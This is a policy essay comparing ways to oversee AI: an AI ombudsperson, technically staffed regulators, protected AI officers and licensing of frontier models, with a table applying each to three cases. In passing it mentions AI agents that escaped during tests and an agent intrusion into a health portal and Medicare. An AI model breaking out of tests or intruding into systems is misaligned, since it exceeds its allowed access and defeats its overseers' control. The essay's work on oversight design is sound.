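An ombudsperson starts with one person's complaint. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service takes complaints about banks, lenders and insurers. It is free to the customer, the industry pays for it, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. In its 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK*, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested exploring a similar service to support people harmed by AI.

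If the rejected American job applicant could use such a service, she would not need a lawyer or 15,000 other people with the same grievance. The ombudsperson would ask the employer for her score and the reasons for the decision, and could order compensation if the employer had broken the law. A caseworker might also notice patterns that no single complainant could see. If one in fifty of the 4,000 Colorado tenants in the earlier hypothetical complained, the service would have 80 files involving different landlords but the same software.

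But she has to suspect something before she can complain, which is where New York City's reliance on complaints failed. An AI ombudsperson would have the same problem unless employers had to tell people about the software, as Colorado's new law requires. The ombudsperson would also need legal power to obtain the vendor's records, since the employer may not know how the tool works.

### Expertise inside regulators and companies

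Britain's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI mainly to existing sector regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, shows what such a regulator can do with the right staff. Its reviewers examine evidence about devices before they go on sale, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the agency can have dangerous products taken off the market.

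A regulator that employed engineers would fix several of the failures described so far. Staff who could read a bias audit properly would probably have caught more of what New York City's consumer agency missed. Engineers could also test a hiring tool by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, without waiting for a complaint or needing the employer's full cooperation.

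The sector model can miss AI uses that fall between sectors, as ChatGPT did when teenagers began to confide in it. A health regulator may not cover an agent that breaks into a health portal during a test, because the agent is not providing health care. Political orders can also stop an expert regulator from acting, however many engineers it employs, as when President Trump told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact.

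A cheaper option is to make one person in each organisation answerable for its AI. American federal agencies already have chief AI officers, whom the White House budget office required in a March 2024 memo. In an April 2025 memo under President Trump, the office kept the role and also asked the officers to promote AI. They can waive safeguards for particular uses of high-impact AI. Someone has to be able to grant exceptions, but it is uncomfortable to give that power to an official whose job includes spreading the technology.

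Europe's data-protection officers are a better model. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint one. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Members of the public can contact the officer about their own data. If organisations had an AI officer with the same protection, the rejected applicant could write to that officer, and the OpenAI engineers who worried about monitoring could take their concerns to someone besides the managers responsible for the release schedule.

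However, the officer would still be an employee, and legal protection against dismissal would not guarantee them a budget or a place in the meeting where executives set the launch date. Without a regulator to report to, the officer may mostly serve as someone for the company to blame.

### Licences for frontier models

The strictest option is to forbid companies to release or even train the most powerful models without permission. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Amodei's June 2026 proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three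 worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power over training is important because a power to block releases would not have stopped agents that escaped during tests. It would reach such agents if officials knew what was going on inside the company, which is presumably why the outline includes evaluators there.

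David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. OpenAI has said that its own stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays", and Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune (2026) that imposing similar duties more widely would burden smaller developers most. Lehane proposes covering only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. That protects a start-up with a modest model, but not a company about to cross the threshold and compete with the incumbents. The concern is reasonable, but it is an argument about where to set the threshold and who should pay for tests, not an argument against testing.

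A more serious weakness, also visible in aviation, is that the regulator depends on the company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI licensing body would know even less about its subject than the aviation regulator did, and it would be under pressure to approve models quickly while Chinese developers released theirs. If it lacked engineers of its own, its licence might do little more than endorse a company's tests.

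### How the options would handle three cases

The table applies the five options to the rejected job applicant, a chatbot user in crisis such as Adam Raine, and the intrusion into Medicare. It shows which of the five parts of effective oversight (a rule, a responsible body, information, power to act and a remedy) each option would add to existing law, assuming the option had roughly the powers of its working model.

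| Option | Rejected job applicant | Chatbot user in crisis | Agent intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigator | Nothing for one rejection; information if it studies a pattern | Body, information and power to investigate, usually after a death | Body, information and power to investigate |
| Ombudsperson | Body, information, power over her case and a remedy | Body, information and a remedy, after the harm | A remedy, if the victim knows and is eligible to complain |
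| Sector regulator with technical staff | Information and power | Rule, body, information and power, if legislators assign chatbots to it | Little, unless a regulator has authority over the developer |
| Responsible AI officer | Information, if the officer must answer her | Information inside the company; power if the officer can delay a release | Information inside the company; power if the officer can stop a test |
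| Licensing body | Nothing | Rule, body, information and power, if the licence covers self-harm and the model is large enough | Rule, body, information and power |

No option supplies all five parts in any of the cases. The ombudsperson comes closest for the job applicant, because discrimination law already provides the rule. Licensing does the most to address agents but would not compensate Australia. For the chatbot user, every option except a regulator, a licence or a strong internal officer would probably come too late.

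The incident investigator and the technically staffed regulator are the best candidates for addressing both present and future risks. An investigator that examines deaths and intrusions today would also build a record of how often companies lose control of their systems, evidence that both sides of the superintelligence debate lack. Engineers who learn to test scoring software will not automatically know how to test a frontier model, but a regulator that already employs engineers can retrain them or hire more. This lends some support to Baum's idea that institutions built for current AI may still be useful later. An ombudsperson would mostly serve people harmed now, and a licensing body would mostly guard against future disasters, so funding either one does involve a choice between present and future needs.

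Governments could reduce the cost of expertise by keeping one technical team that several regulators share. An engineer might spend the spring testing hiring tools and the autumn helping to investigate an AI agent. Sharing works only if the regulators use the team. New York City's consumer agency, for example, did not use the technology office that could have helped it. A legislature that sets up a shared team should require regulators to consult it in difficult cases, and give the team the authority to raise a concern when they don't.
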